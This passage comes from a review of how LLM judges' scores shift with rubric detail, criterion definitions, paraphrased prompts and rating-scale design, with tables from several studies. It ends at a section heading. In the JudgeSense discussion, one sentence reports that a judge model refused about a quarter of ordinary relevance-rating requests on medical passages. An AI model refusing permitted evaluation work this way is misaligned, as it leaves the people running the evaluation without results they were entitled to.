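The third row is the most worrying. One summary reported a man's opinion that other brands of tablet are better than Apple's, and the altered version had him call Apple the best. The new sentence is just as grammatical and readable, yet alterations of this kind lowered a text's scores for grammaticality and readability by nearly three points each. Someone who used this judge to measure readability and truthfulness separately would get two scores that both largely reflected truthfulness. Reordering the sentences barely changed the score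 for coherence, the quality it was meant to damage.

Scores for different criteria became more alike when the descriptions were less detailed, but much of the overlap remained even with detailed ones. The judge showed the same oversensitivity to grammar and contradictions when the researchers left the criterion blank, which suggests that it applies a default standard of quality whatever criterion it is given. Telling the judge to consider only the given criterion, having it list the relevant problems first, and having it check its own rating afterwards each helped only slightly, and not reliably.

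GPT-4 detected the intended damage better than GPT-3.5 but was worse at ignoring damage unrelated to the criterion. Prometheus, a smaller model trained specifically to evaluate text, did worst at both.

People did respond to the descriptions. Hu and colleagues asked 40 annotators which criteria each kind of damage should affect. With more detailed definitions, the annotators agreed more with one another and matched the researchers' expectations more closely, reaching 94.4% with the detailed definitions. This makes it harder to blame badly written definitions for the judges' behaviour.

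The judges may have changed so little because they ignored the definitions, or because the definitions added nothing to what they had learned in training. Hu and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely. They compiled their definitions from about 300 papers, and a model trained on similar papers would probably have learned to link each criterion's name with a similar definition. Detailed definitions made a clear difference only for uncommon terms such as "non-hallucination", which fits this explanation. But separating the two explanations would require giving the judge a definition that conflicts with the term's usual meaning.

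The experiment also tested worked examples, the last step towards an expert rubric. When GPT-3.5 analysed each summary before rating it, its average correlation with expert ratings was 0.52 without examples, 0.37 with one and 0.49 with five. When it gave only a score, five examples raised the correlation from 0.40 to 0.46. A single example may lower the correlation by drawing the model's attention to features that happen to be in that example.

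### Definitions of labels

Many evaluators ask the judge for a label, such as "toxic" or "negative", and here too the name can influence the judge more than the definition does. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) cites recent evidence that language models may rely on label names or surface cues instead of the definitions supplied, and that richer guidance can improve accuracy without making a model follow the rules. Evaluators therefore can't conclude that a judge is applying a definition just because accuracy rose after they added it.

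Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, tested definitions as part of a larger experiment. They varied four features of the prompt independently: whether it defined the labels, whether it asked for a label or a numerical score, whether it asked for an explanation, and whether it was long or concise. This gave 16 prompts for most tasks. The definitions were the ones that the original human annotators had used. The table gives the percentage of correct labels without and with definitions:

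| Task | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic or not | 69.5 → 73.1 | 82.7 → 81.1 | 31.4 → 24.2 |
| A tweet's stance on a rumour | 61.8 → 61.5 | 61.7 → 60.9 | 7.4 → 7.3 |
| How a headline frames the news | 53.2 → 67.8 | 62.1 → 76.3 | 37.7 → 38.1 |

The largest gains were for news frames, where scholars had sorted headlines about gun violence into nine categories such as "public opinion" and "society and culture". Those names don't make clear which headlines belong in each category, so it makes sense that GPT-3.5 benefited from the definitions. PaLM 2's gain on the same task means very little, because with definitions in the prompt it gave a valid answer for fewer than 1% of the headlines, and its accuracy was calculated only on those.

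Accuracy is also a poor measure for toxicity, because 83% of the comments in the dataset were not toxic. A judge that answered "no" every time would have scored 83%, higher than every figure in the first row. GPT-3.5 also improved on F1, which gives more weight to the rarer label, but only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67.

The experiment included sentiment but did not test definitions of it, because the dataset's creators had not released any. However, requiring GPT-3.5 to explain its answers raised the share of film reviews it called neutral from 20% to 54%, compared with 18% in the human labels, and lowered its accuracy from 46% to 36%. Anyone adding a definition of sentiment to a prompt should therefore keep the output instructions the same, because changing them may have a much larger effect that hides the effect of the definition.

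*The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (2025) describes one expert definition of sentiment. Annotators labelled 400 posts from online health communities, discussed their disagreements and turned the results into a codebook. The codebook defines each label, gives rules for mixed and implied sentiment, and includes examples with the reasons for their labels. The study's simplest prompt already contains the definitions and decision rules, so comparing it with the longer prompt can show what the examples add, but not what the definitions add.

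### Facts about the case

The largest effects of detail come from rubrics written for a single case. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (Baek, Hur and Kim, 2026), four open models from recent families recommended diabetes treatment for 16 invented patients. The same models then judged the recommendations on seven questions, including whether the plan took account of the patient's other illnesses, warned of side effects and met South Korea's insurance coverage rules.

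Without the rubric, the judge gave a score from 0 to 100 for each question. The rubric listed what a good plan for that patient should contain, and three senior diabetes specialists had checked the list. When using it, the judge gave each item 0, 1 or 2 points, and the score was the total as a percentage of the maximum. A plan that earned 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0 points on five items would get 5 out of 10, or a score of 50.

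To create a known difference in quality, the researchers had each model write some recommendations from memory and others using reference documents. The ranges below cover the seven questions.

| | Without the rubric | With the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 74 to 78 | 27 to 66 |
| Share of scores of 80 or more | 41% to 52% | 11% to 34% |
| Gap in favour of recommendations written with documents | 10 to 17 points | 20 to 72 points |

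The rubric widened the gap between the two kinds of recommendation by a factor of 1.76 to 5.10, depending on the question. The smallest drop in average score was 8 points, on the question about other illnesses, and the largest was 50 points, on the question about insurance coverage. One would expect this pattern if the rubric mainly supplies missing facts. Textbooks explain how to change diabetes treatment for a patient with heart failure, but a model is much less likely to know one country's current reimbursement rules.

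The effect can't be attributed to the added detail alone, because the rubric also changed the scoring procedure from one overall number to a sum of small decisions. Baek and colleagues say that their design can't separate the two. Even the prompt without the rubric described what different ranges of scores meant. The middle half of the scores also covered a range 1.68 to 3.67 times as wide with the rubric, so some of the larger gap may simply reflect this wider spread.

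The rubric changed some of the ranking as well as stretching the scores. Without it, the judges scored Gemma 4's recommendations higher than Qwen 3.5's, and with it they scored Qwen 3.5's higher, on all seven questions. A hospital using these scores to choose between the two models would pick a different one depending on the prompt. The rubric is probably the better guide, given who checked it, but the experiment can't confirm that because no clinicians scored the recommendations.

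The rubric also made Nemotron's scores vary more when it judged the same recommendation several times. Their standard deviation rose from 5.7 to 12.6 points, while Gemma 4's stayed at about 3. An evaluator who adds a rubric may need more repeated runs with a judge like Nemotron.

Dhole and Agichtein (2026) compared more levels of detail in *RubricRAG*, using HealthBench, a set of health questions for which doctors had written both answers and rubrics. Judges from the Qwen family had to tell a doctor's answer from a bad one with no rubric, with five general criteria such as accuracy and completeness, with 37 more specific criteria shared across many questions, or with a rubric for that question. The question-specific rubrics worked best, and the 37 shared criteria also beat having no rubric. The judges often decided that both answers met the coarser criteria, which led to many ties.

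Dhole and Agichtein made the bad answers in a way that favours the specific rubrics. A model wrote them to satisfy rubrics that belonged to other, randomly chosen questions. Such an answer might be accurate and clear but irrelevant to the question, which a question-specific rubric is well suited to catch. The advantage could be smaller for the mistakes that real systems make, such as a wrong dose in an otherwise relevant answer.

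*DEER* (2025), a benchmark for long research reports, combines the two kinds of detail. Its judges get the same list of specific criteria for every report, plus an expert's notes on what a good report on that topic should cover. The shared list keeps scores comparable across topics, and the notes help the judges notice errors and omissions they would otherwise miss.

### Unusual criteria and weaker judges

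An unfamiliar criterion is worth defining, but the definition may not help. Murugadoss and colleagues found that full rubrics had the largest average benefit for engagement criteria, such as empathy and surprise. But for insightfulness and metacognition, which are not everyday criteria either, the judge's correlation with human ratings was lower with the rubric than with only the criterion's name. It fell from 0.444 to 0.339 for insightfulness and from 0.436 to 0.330 for metacognition. A rubric can apparently make a judge agree less with human raters, even when those raters worked from the same guidelines.

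The evidence for giving weaker judges more detail is also mixed. Llama 3 8B and Mistral gained the most from full rubrics on average, perhaps because without them they applied the criteria less like the raters did. But on groundedness, both did worse with the rubric than with only the criterion's name. Long instructions can also make a small model give fewer valid answers. When Atreja and colleagues added definitions of the nine news frames, the share of valid answers from Falcon 7B dropped from 65% to 38%.

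A rubric also can't make up for a judge's inability to do the task. On logical correctness, GPT-4 Turbo's scores had an average correlation of 0.68 with human ratings across the prompts, compared with 0.34 for Llama 3 70B and 0.33 for Phi-3. The judges other than GPT-4 Turbo mostly gave high scores to wrong solutions. Telling such a judge that a 5 means "entirely correct" doesn't help it find the mistake in a proof. Giving it a correct solution for comparison might help, because that again adds information about the specific case.

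Even a capable judge with a detailed rubric can face a decision that the rubric doesn't settle. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gives an example in which two travel plans each pass some criteria and fail others, and the rubric doesn't say how much each criterion counts. One set of weights consistent with the rubric favors the first plan by 0.70 to 0.30, and another favors the second by the same margin. A judge that picks a winner may well agree with a human rater, but its verdict doesn't come from the rubric. The evaluator has to write down which criterion takes priority when they conflict, because more careful reasoning and longer definitions of the individual criteria can't settle that.

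## Experiments that reword the criterion and keep its meaning

Adding detail to a prompt also changes its phrasing, so a longer definition can shift scores for reasons unrelated to its content. Researchers isolate the effect of phrasing by rewording the prompt without changing its meaning. Any score shift larger than the variation between identical runs is then a fault in the judge. In the largest such experiment, rewording seldom changed a choice between two answers but changed many ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Detailed instructions seem to make ratings steadier. However, it is often hard to establish that a paraphrase keeps the meaning.

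### The same request in two wordings

Bellibatlu and colleagues built JudgeSense from 880 items in four collections that people had already labelled. The judges decided whether each of 250 statements was true, rated the coherence of 250 news summaries from 1 to 5, and chose the more relevant passage in 250 pairs about COVID-19 and the better chatbot answer in 130 pairs. The team wrote five wordings of the request for each task, and every judge saw each item under two of them. One coherence wording begins "Rate the coherence of this text", and another begins "Score this text's coherence". Both label the ends of the scale "incoherent" and "very coherent" without defining coherence.

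The Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of items that get the same verdict under both wordings.

Suppose a judge rates five summaries under wording A, under A again, and under B:

| Summary | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Wording A again | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Wording B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Wordings A and B produce the same rating for summaries 1, 3 and 4, so the JSS is 3/5, or 0.6. But the rating of summary 5 also changed when the judge got wording A twice, so its self-agreement is only 4/5, or 0.8. Subtracting the JSS from the self-agreement gives a loss of 20 percentage points.

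The table gives this loss for seven of the 25 judges. The averages cover every judge that agreed with itself at least 90% of the time on that task.

| Judge | True or false | Coherence, 1–5 | More relevant passage | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.4 | 33.2 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10.2 | 33.0 | 7.0 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.4 | 27.2 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4 | 20.6 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
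| Mistral Medium | 9.2 | 8.6 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.4 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.6 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Average | 5.7 | 18.1 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

Coherence ratings were so unstable partly because a five-point scale has more boundaries between scores than a two-way choice. When the team merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the average loss fell to 7.4 points. A two-way choice can also hide a change. If one wording makes a judge 95% likely to answer "yes" and another makes it 55% likely, the judge will normally answer "yes" to both at temperature 0. The small losses on the other three tasks are therefore weak evidence that rewording changes the judge's underlying probabilities less on those tasks.

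Seven of the 25 judges are Alibaba's Qwen models, and models from one developer probably share weaknesses. Once Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for this, only the losses for coherence and for true or false were clearly above two points, the smallest loss they consider meaningful. They set that threshold after seeing the first judge's results. They also tested few flagship models and none from OpenAI, so the averages may not describe the strongest current judges.

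A judge would get a JSS of 1.0 even if it scored every item wrongly, as long as it gave each item the same score under both wordings. On coherence, the most accurate judge matched the experts' rounded average rating on only 45.2% of summaries, while answering "4" every time would have matched it on 34.8%.

Most of the changed coherence ratings moved by a single point. If the increases and decreases cancel out, the average over many summaries barely changes. If a judge changes 20% of its ratings and each one drops by a point, the average falls by 0.2. The JSS is the same in both cases, so an evaluator who reports averages also needs to compare the average score under each wording.

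Some disagreements come from unreadable answers rather than changes of judgement. On the relevance task, the scoring program couldn't read 32.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers under one set of wordings and 12.2% under the other, and it counted each unreadable answer as a disagreement. Sonnet also refused about a quarter of the requests on this task, possibly because the passages were medical. An evaluator who drops refusals and unreadable answers may therefore be comparing the wordings on two different sets of texts.

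### How noise can hide the effect of wording

Subtracting a judge's disagreement with itself looks like a fair correction for rerun noise, but it can make an unstable judge look stable. Suppose a judge gives a text the score k with probability p<sub>k</sub> under one wording and q<sub>k</sub> under the other. Two answers to different wordings match with probability Σp<sub>k</sub>q<sub>k</sub>. Two answers to the same wording match with probability Σp<sub>k</sub>² or Σq<sub>k</sub>². If we average those two and subtract, the expected result is

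$$\sum_k p_k q_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2\Big) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

The differences in probability are squared, so the measure shrinks quickly when noise spreads a judge's answers over several scores. Take two invented judges whose average score drops by 0.4 points when the wording changes:

- The steady judge always repeats its scores. Under the new wording, four texts in ten drop from 4 to 3 and the rest stay the same. Its agreement with itself is 1.0 and its JSS is 0.6, so its loss is 40 points.
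- The noisy judge gives every text a 4 with probability 0.7 and a 3 with probability 0.3, and the new wording swaps those probabilities. Its agreement with itself is 0.58 and its JSS is 0.42, so its loss is only 16 points.

Someone who chose a judge by this measure would pick the noisy one, although the new wording lowers both judges' average scores equally. Averaging each judge's scores over several runs under each wording would show the same drop for both.

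Bellibatlu and colleagues saw the same effect with a real judge. When they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, software that passed it the items in batches of 50 and gave them no control over temperature, its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and its agreement across wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. The measured loss, which is the difference between the two, therefore shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points, even though the ratings had become much less reliable. On the true-or-false task, the loss shrank from 4.4 points to 1.0.

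The team's 90% minimum for self-agreement guards against this. The rule excluded 11 of the 98 combinations of judge and task with a result. It also raised the average coherence loss, which would be 15.8 points with every judge included. Coherence has by far the largest loss with or without the rule.

### Typos, line breaks and synonyms

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made much smaller edits. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Choi and colleagues treat each text as a student and each version of the prompt as an exam question. In their model, the probability that a text gets a score of at least k is

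$$P(\text{score} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - \beta_k)}}$$

where θ is the quality of the text, which is the same for every version of the prompt. Each version has its own α, which measures how sharply it separates good texts from bad ones, and its own β<sub>k</sub>, the quality at which a text has an even chance of scoring k or more. If α is 2 and β<sub>4</sub> is 0.5, a text of quality 1 has a 73% chance of getting at least a 4. If a typo in the prompt raised β<sub>4</sub> to 1.5, that chance would fall to 27%.

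The team compared each original prompt with three edited versions. One had typos in up to five words ("task" became "tsak"), one had three extra line breaks, and one replaced five verbs or adjectives with synonyms ("evaluate" became "assess"). None of the edits changed the names of the criteria. Seven judges released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated summaries, chatbot replies and images.

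Choi and colleagues measure consistency across prompts separately from reliability. For consistency, they group the texts by the score they got under one version of the prompt and calculate how much estimated quality varies within each group. They average this over the groups, repeat the calculation for the other three versions, and divide the standard deviation of the four averages by their mean to get C<sub>V</sub>. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.02 and the mean is 0.30, C<sub>V</sub> is 0.07. They accept values up to 0.10.

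Reliability is the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between texts:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance of the quality estimates}}{\text{variance of the quality estimates} + \text{average uncertainty}}$$

With a variance of 0.8 and an average uncertainty of 0.2, ρ is 0.8. They accept values of at least 0.7.

C<sub>V</sub> wouldn't change if an edit lowered every score by exactly one point, because the same texts would still be grouped together.

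No judge met both standards on every criterion. For the fluency of summaries, GPT-4o had a C<sub>V</sub> of 0.06 and GPT-4o mini had 0.60. Gemini 2.5 Flash had values of 1.0 or more on all six image criteria, although its reliability on them was above 0.9. Choi and colleagues' results on model size are mixed, although they conclude that larger models are more consistent on text. Qwen3 235B was more consistent than Qwen3 30B on summaries, but much less consistent on two of the five criteria for chatbot answers, coherence (0.78 against 0.21) and verbosity (0.74 against 0.20). Bellibatlu and colleagues also found no steady gain from size among three Qwen3 models.

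The most useful part of the study tests longer definitions. The original prompt for rating replies in a conversation defines understandability as whether "the response is understandable". The detailed version has the judge mark down grammatical errors, unclear references and gaps in logic, and it expands the other four definitions in a similar way. With the longer definitions, C<sub>V</sub> fell from 0.23 to 0.16 and reliability stayed at 0.71, averaged over the five criteria and every judge except GPT-4o mini.

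A detailed definition may be worth writing even if it doesn't improve agreement with human ratings, as it often didn't in the experiments that added detail. A judge given a vague definition probably has to fill in the rest, and small changes in the prompt can affect how it does so. A longer definition leaves less to fill in but doesn't make the judge better at telling good replies from bad ones.

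None of the four versions was a rerun of the unchanged prompt, so some of the variation could be noise, even at temperature 0. Both the short and the detailed prompts also give the naturalness scale as 1 to 5 in one place and 1 to 3 in another, which could have caused some of the instability.

With detailed definitions, asking for reasoning before the score lowered Llama 4 Maverick's average C<sub>V</sub> from 0.16 to 0.06 but raised GPT-4o mini's from 0.15 to 0.33. The reasoning prompt also had a different scale in its output format, so reasoning wasn't the only change.

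### Interpreting the rubric once

If a judge interprets the rubric afresh for every text, small differences in wording can affect every score. In *RULERS*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) instead have a model interpret the rubric once, turning it into a fixed checklist of 20 items. The judge gives each item 0, 1 or 2 points and supports its decisions with evidence from the text. A final step uses human-scored texts to map the results onto the human scale.

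The team tested RULERS and several other systems on the original rubric, a version in reverse order and a paraphrase, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Agreement with human ratings stayed fairly level for RULERS but tended to shift more for methods that relied more directly on the rubric's original text. RULERS had a smaller advantage on a short, simple rubric, which left less room for interpretation.

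Hong and colleagues measure agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa in which a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. These are the figures for the original rubrics:

| Texts | Direct scoring, mapped to the human scale | RULERS without the fixed checklist | Full RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.541 | 0.677 | 0.708 |
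| Summaries | 0.366 | 0.341 | 0.398 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.345 | 0.506 | 0.529 |
| Short texts generated from data | 0.561 | 0.548 | 0.614 |

Keeping the checklist fixed helped on all four sets of texts, but each gain is small compared with its margin of error. The table also doesn't show that the fixed checklist caused the stability under rewording, because it covers only the original rubrics. The mapping to the human scale may also have contributed to that stability. Hong and colleagues saw a weaker stabilizing effect in another method that adjusts scores afterwards, and such an adjustment can cancel out a change in strictness. Agreement with people can also stay the same while individual scores change, as it did for the reshuffled wording in the invented example at the start.

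When the checklist is fixed, the model interprets the rubric as it writes the checklist. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o convert each rubric three times. The checklists nearly always kept to the rubric's content, but the evidence they required varied widely. For texts generated from data, an average of 10.7 out of 20 items required a quotation from a single sentence, with a standard deviation of 8.1. Evaluators should read the checklist before scoring with it, because any misreading of the rubric will affect every score in the same direction.

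### Ranking texts instead of rating them

A wording that makes a judge stricter lowers its ratings but needn't change which of two texts it prefers. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, compared the two approaches by measuring how strongly texts support or oppose values such as benevolence. For the ratings, judges scored each text directly from −10 to 10. For the rankings, judges put small groups of texts in order, usually two at a time, and a statistical model converted the results to the same scale. With two texts, the model assumes that

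$$P(\text{text } i \text{ ranks above text } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

where θ is how strongly a text supports the value. If θ is one unit higher for one text than for another, the judge should rank it higher 73% of the time.

Paraphrasing the prompt changed direct ratings by 3.6 points on average and ranking-based scores by 2.3 points. Ranking also put 84.2% of pairs in the same order as the human labels, compared with 77.4% for direct rating.

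Some of the improvement may come from repetition. A direct rating is a single answer, whereas a ranking-based score combines many comparisons, which averages out noise. To isolate the benefit of ranking, Kim and colleagues would need to compare it with the average of an equal number of direct ratings. Even with ranking, a 2.3-point change remains, which is more than a tenth of the 20-point scale. Ranking also needs more model calls and a set of comparison texts. Adding better texts to that set can lower a text's score.

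### Does the paraphrase ask the same question?

All of these results depend on the reworded prompt having the same meaning as the original, and the checks for that are weak. Bellibatlu and colleagues used a program to confirm that both wordings in a pair allow the same answers, don't reverse the question, name the right criterion and aren't near copies. A pair can pass these checks and still require slightly different judgements. No person or independent model compared the wordings in the 40 pairs. An earlier check by models had approved every pair, but the team disregards it because the models had consulted the program that generated the wordings instead of judging the pairs themselves.

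In the first version of JudgeSense, which the team withdrew, one wording asked whether a response contained factual errors, so "yes" meant the opposite of what it meant under the other wordings. A judge that answered both questions correctly counted as inconsistent. Verdicts changed at almost the same rate for every judge, which suggested a fault in the prompts, because a weakness in the judges should vary from model to model.

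The same reasoning makes the current coherence result more credible. Mistral Medium gave 89.2% of the summaries the same rating under both wordings, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 66.8% of the same summaries. If a difference in meaning were the main cause of Llama's rating changes, Mistral should have changed its ratings about as often, unless it failed to detect the difference. All five wordings also use "coherence" or "coherent" and the same labels for the ends of the scale. The wordings for choosing between chatbot answers are less close in meaning, because they describe the answer to choose as "better", "of higher quality" or "stronger". For example, a short, friendly answer could be better for a worried user without being stronger.

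Replacing a single word with a synonym can cause the same problem. Choi and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for synonyms that kept the meaning. In a prompt for rating coherence and complexity separately, the model replaced "consistent" with "coherent" and "sophisticated" with "complex". Each replacement could make one criterion overlap with another, so a change in score might be reasonable.

Hong and colleagues' example of a paraphrased rubric has a similar flaw. The original gives the lowest score to an explanation that is "confusing and impossible to follow", and the paraphrase gives it to writing that is "incoherent and completely lacks readability". A proof with a missing step may be impossible to follow even if every sentence is readable.

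If the paraphrase changes the criterion's meaning, the experiment counts the resulting score changes as the judge's errors, even though the judge followed its instructions. If the paraphrase is almost identical to the original, the experiment can miss how much scores would change when a colleague rewrites the prompt from scratch. Choi and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a full rewrite as a new measuring instrument that needs its own tests. That is reasonable for someone who uses one prompt throughout, but it doesn't help a reader compare two companies' readability scores when each company wrote its own prompt.

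A better check would be to have people rate a sample of texts under both wordings, and rate some of them twice under the same wording. If their ratings differ more between wordings than between repeats, the wordings probably differ in meaning. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that equal meaning is a property of the pair of instructions, and their 880 items use only 40 pairs, so the work is manageable. Without such a check, a loss of three or four points, like those for relevance and for the better answer, could come from either the judges or the paraphrases.

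## Experiments that change the rating scale and its labels

Changing the numbers a judge may answer with can change its scores by more than a simple conversion between scales would, even when the metric's definition stays the same. In the most thorough test so far, one change of scale moved scores by about a tenth of the range and put about a fifth of the texts in a different category. Negative numbers caused the most trouble, and only for toxicity, a quality with no opposite. Adding a rubric hardly helped.

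### Sixteen scales for the same texts

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models from 2026, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, rate 1,700 sentences from US news for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity. They varied three features of the scale:

- Format: whole numbers only, or decimals too.
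- Range: 3, 5, 11 or 21 points.
- Sign: centred on zero, such as −5 to +5, or without negative numbers, such as 0 to 10.

Combining these gives 16 scales. To compare them, the team converted each score r on a scale from a to b into a number between 0 and 1:

$$z = \frac{r - a}{b - a}$$

They then compared pairs of scales that differ in only one feature. They measured numerical sensitivity as the mean absolute difference between the normalised scores on the two scales. For semantic sensitivity, they divided the range from 0 to 1 into equal thirds and calculated the share of texts whose scores fell in different thirds on the two scales. For toxicity, the thirds stand for "not toxic", "moderately toxic" and "extremely toxic".

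Here is an invented comment, "Only an idiot would vote for this budget", with invented whole-number scores:

| Scale | Score | Normalised score | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 4 | 4/10 = 0.40 | Moderately toxic |
| −5 to +5 | 2 | (2 + 5)/10 = 0.70 | Extremely toxic |
| 1 to 5 | 2 | (2 − 1)/4 = 0.25 | Not toxic |

Compared with the 0–10 scale, adding negative numbers changes the score by 0.30 and shortening the range changes it by 0.15. Either change puts the comment in a different category, partly because of where the analysis sets the boundaries between thirds of the scale. On the five-point scale, the prompt labels a 2 "slightly toxic", but the analysis counts it as "not toxic".

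These are the averages over all tasks, models and prompts:

| Feature changed | Change in normalised score | Texts in another category |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Range | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Sign | 0.085 | 20.3% |

The three features look equally important here, but the share of texts that changed category differed greatly between tasks. Depending on the feature, 8% to 10% of film reviews changed category when rated for sentiment, 13% to 15% of news sentences when rated for political leaning, and 29% to 40% of comments when rated for toxicity. The task explained 59% of the variation in category changes, while the choice of model explained about 1%.

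Some of this movement is unavoidable, because a three-point scale in whole numbers can only produce 0, 0.5 and 1. If a judge's scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and requiring whole numbers only rounded them, the average shift would be 0.125 on a 3-point scale and 0.0125 on a 21-point scale. Jo and colleagues measured 0.146 and 0.078, so rounding could explain most of the shift on the short scale but very little of it on the long one. Rounding would also move about 17% of texts into a different category on the 3-point scale and under 2% on the 21-point scale, but the measured share was between 18% and 20% at every scale length.

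Random variation between runs probably explains another part of the differences in scores. The team ran three of the five models at temperature 1 and reported no repeat ratings on an unchanged scale. But random variation wouldn't push scores in one direction, the way negative numbers did for toxicity.

### One-sided and two-sided qualities

Sentiment and political leaning are bipolar, meaning they run from one thing to its opposite, with a neutral point in between. Toxicity is unipolar, meaning it runs from none to a lot. A weather report, for example, contains no toxicity, but it isn't the opposite of a toxic comment.

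A scale from −5 to +5 suits sentiment, since −5 can mean very negative and 0 neutral. For toxicity, the meaning of −5 isn't obvious. Jo and colleagues told the judge to give the lowest score to a text with no toxicity, but the models still seem to have scored comments as if 0 meant "not toxic". When the scale allowed decimals, 47% to 52% of comments fell in its "extremely toxic" third if it included negative numbers, compared with 12% to 22% if it didn't.

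If the invented comment is 40% of the way from harmless to extremely toxic, it gets a 4 on the 0–10 scale, which becomes 0.40 after normalisation. On the −5 to +5 scale, a judge that treats 0 as harmless would give the same comment a 2, which becomes 0.70. That judge would give a harmless comment a 0, which becomes 0.50 and counts as moderately toxic.

Toxicity was the only one-sided quality in the experiment, so something else about the task could have contributed. People make a similar shift, which makes the explanation more convincing. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) reports a survey in which 1,032 German adults rated their success in life from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". On a scale from 0 to 10, 34% chose 5 or lower. On a scale from −5 to +5, 13% chose the equivalent numbers, 0 or lower. With both scales converted to 0–10, the average rating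 rose from 6.4 to 7.3.

Schwarz and colleagues think the numbers changed what "not at all successful" meant. The phrase suggests an absence of success next to a 0, but failure next to a −5. Someone who has had no major successes or failures might choose a low number on the first scale and one near the midpoint on the second.

In a follow-up with 101 students, the shift was about as strong when they rated their parents, which suggests that it isn't simply due to people's dislike of giving themselves negative numbers. In another, 22 students saw a stranger's rating of his satisfaction with his health and guessed how often he had seen a doctor in the past month. They guessed 2.2 visits on average if he had chosen −4, and 1.0 if he had chosen the equivalent rating of 1 on the 0–10 scale. The sample is tiny, but this experiment is the closest to an LLM judge's task, because the students had no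 reason to protect their own image.

Negative numbers on a scale can also lower people's ratings. In *Between two minds*, Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025) asked more than 3,300 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain to rate how climate change would affect the world, from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". On the −5 to +5 scale, 82% answered below the midpoint, compared with 71% on the 0–10 scale. Bottoni and Aizpurua suggest that negative numbers let people express how serious they thought the problem was, although the study had no questions on other topics to test this. If the direction of the effect depends on the topic, an evaluator can't convert scores between the two scales by subtracting a constant.

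Both Schwarz and colleagues and Jo and colleagues recommend scales without negative numbers for one-sided qualities. It is not always obvious whether a criterion is one-sided. "Untruthful" might mean that a text contains few true statements or that it contains false ones. A text consisting only of "Good morning!" would be at the bottom of a scale for how much truth it contains, but in the middle of a scale from false to true.

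Labels for the points between the ends of a scale may also help. In survey experiments on people, *Words, numbers, and visual heuristics in web surveys* found that changing the ends affected answers only when the points between them had no labels. Jo and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Changing the sign moved 24.4% of texts to another category on decimal scales, with labels only at the ends and the middle, and 16.3% on whole-number scales, most of which had more labels. The two kinds of scale also allow different numbers, so the labels may not explain the difference.

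### Turning a judgement into a number

Half of Jo and colleagues' prompts included a rubric. The toxicity rubric listed hate and harassment, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats, and described weak, middling and strong evidence of each. The judge scored these components and then gave an overall score. Including the rubric changed average sensitivity by at most 0.007, whichever feature of the scale changed. For the category changes, that is less than one percentage point.

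The rubric didn't steady the scores. It should have if they had moved because the criterion was vague, so the more likely cause is how models turn a judgement into a number. This is compatible with Choi and colleagues' finding that longer definitions made scores somewhat steadier when the prompt contained typos or synonyms. A longer definition clarifies what the judge should look for, but doesn't specify whether a mild insult is a 2 or a 4.

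The rubric in this experiment didn't say so either. It didn't describe each score separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether doing that would help. The judge also used the same scale for the components and the final rating, so misreading the scale could have affected both.

Raising the three open models from their lowest to their highest reasoning setting helped only slightly. The share of texts that changed category fell by 2.6 percentage points for changes of sign and 1.1 for changes of format, but it didn't fall for changes of range.

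In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were correct.

When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the ratings stayed bunched near the top. A model that gives a 90 on both scales has a normalised score of 0.90 on the 0 to 100 scale but 0.75 on the 60 to 100 scale. The preference for round numbers also persisted on unusual ranges such as 0 to 73. Rating confidence in an answer differs from rating someone else's text, but a judge that favours particular numbers would produce much the same shifts.

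### Order, labels and reference answers

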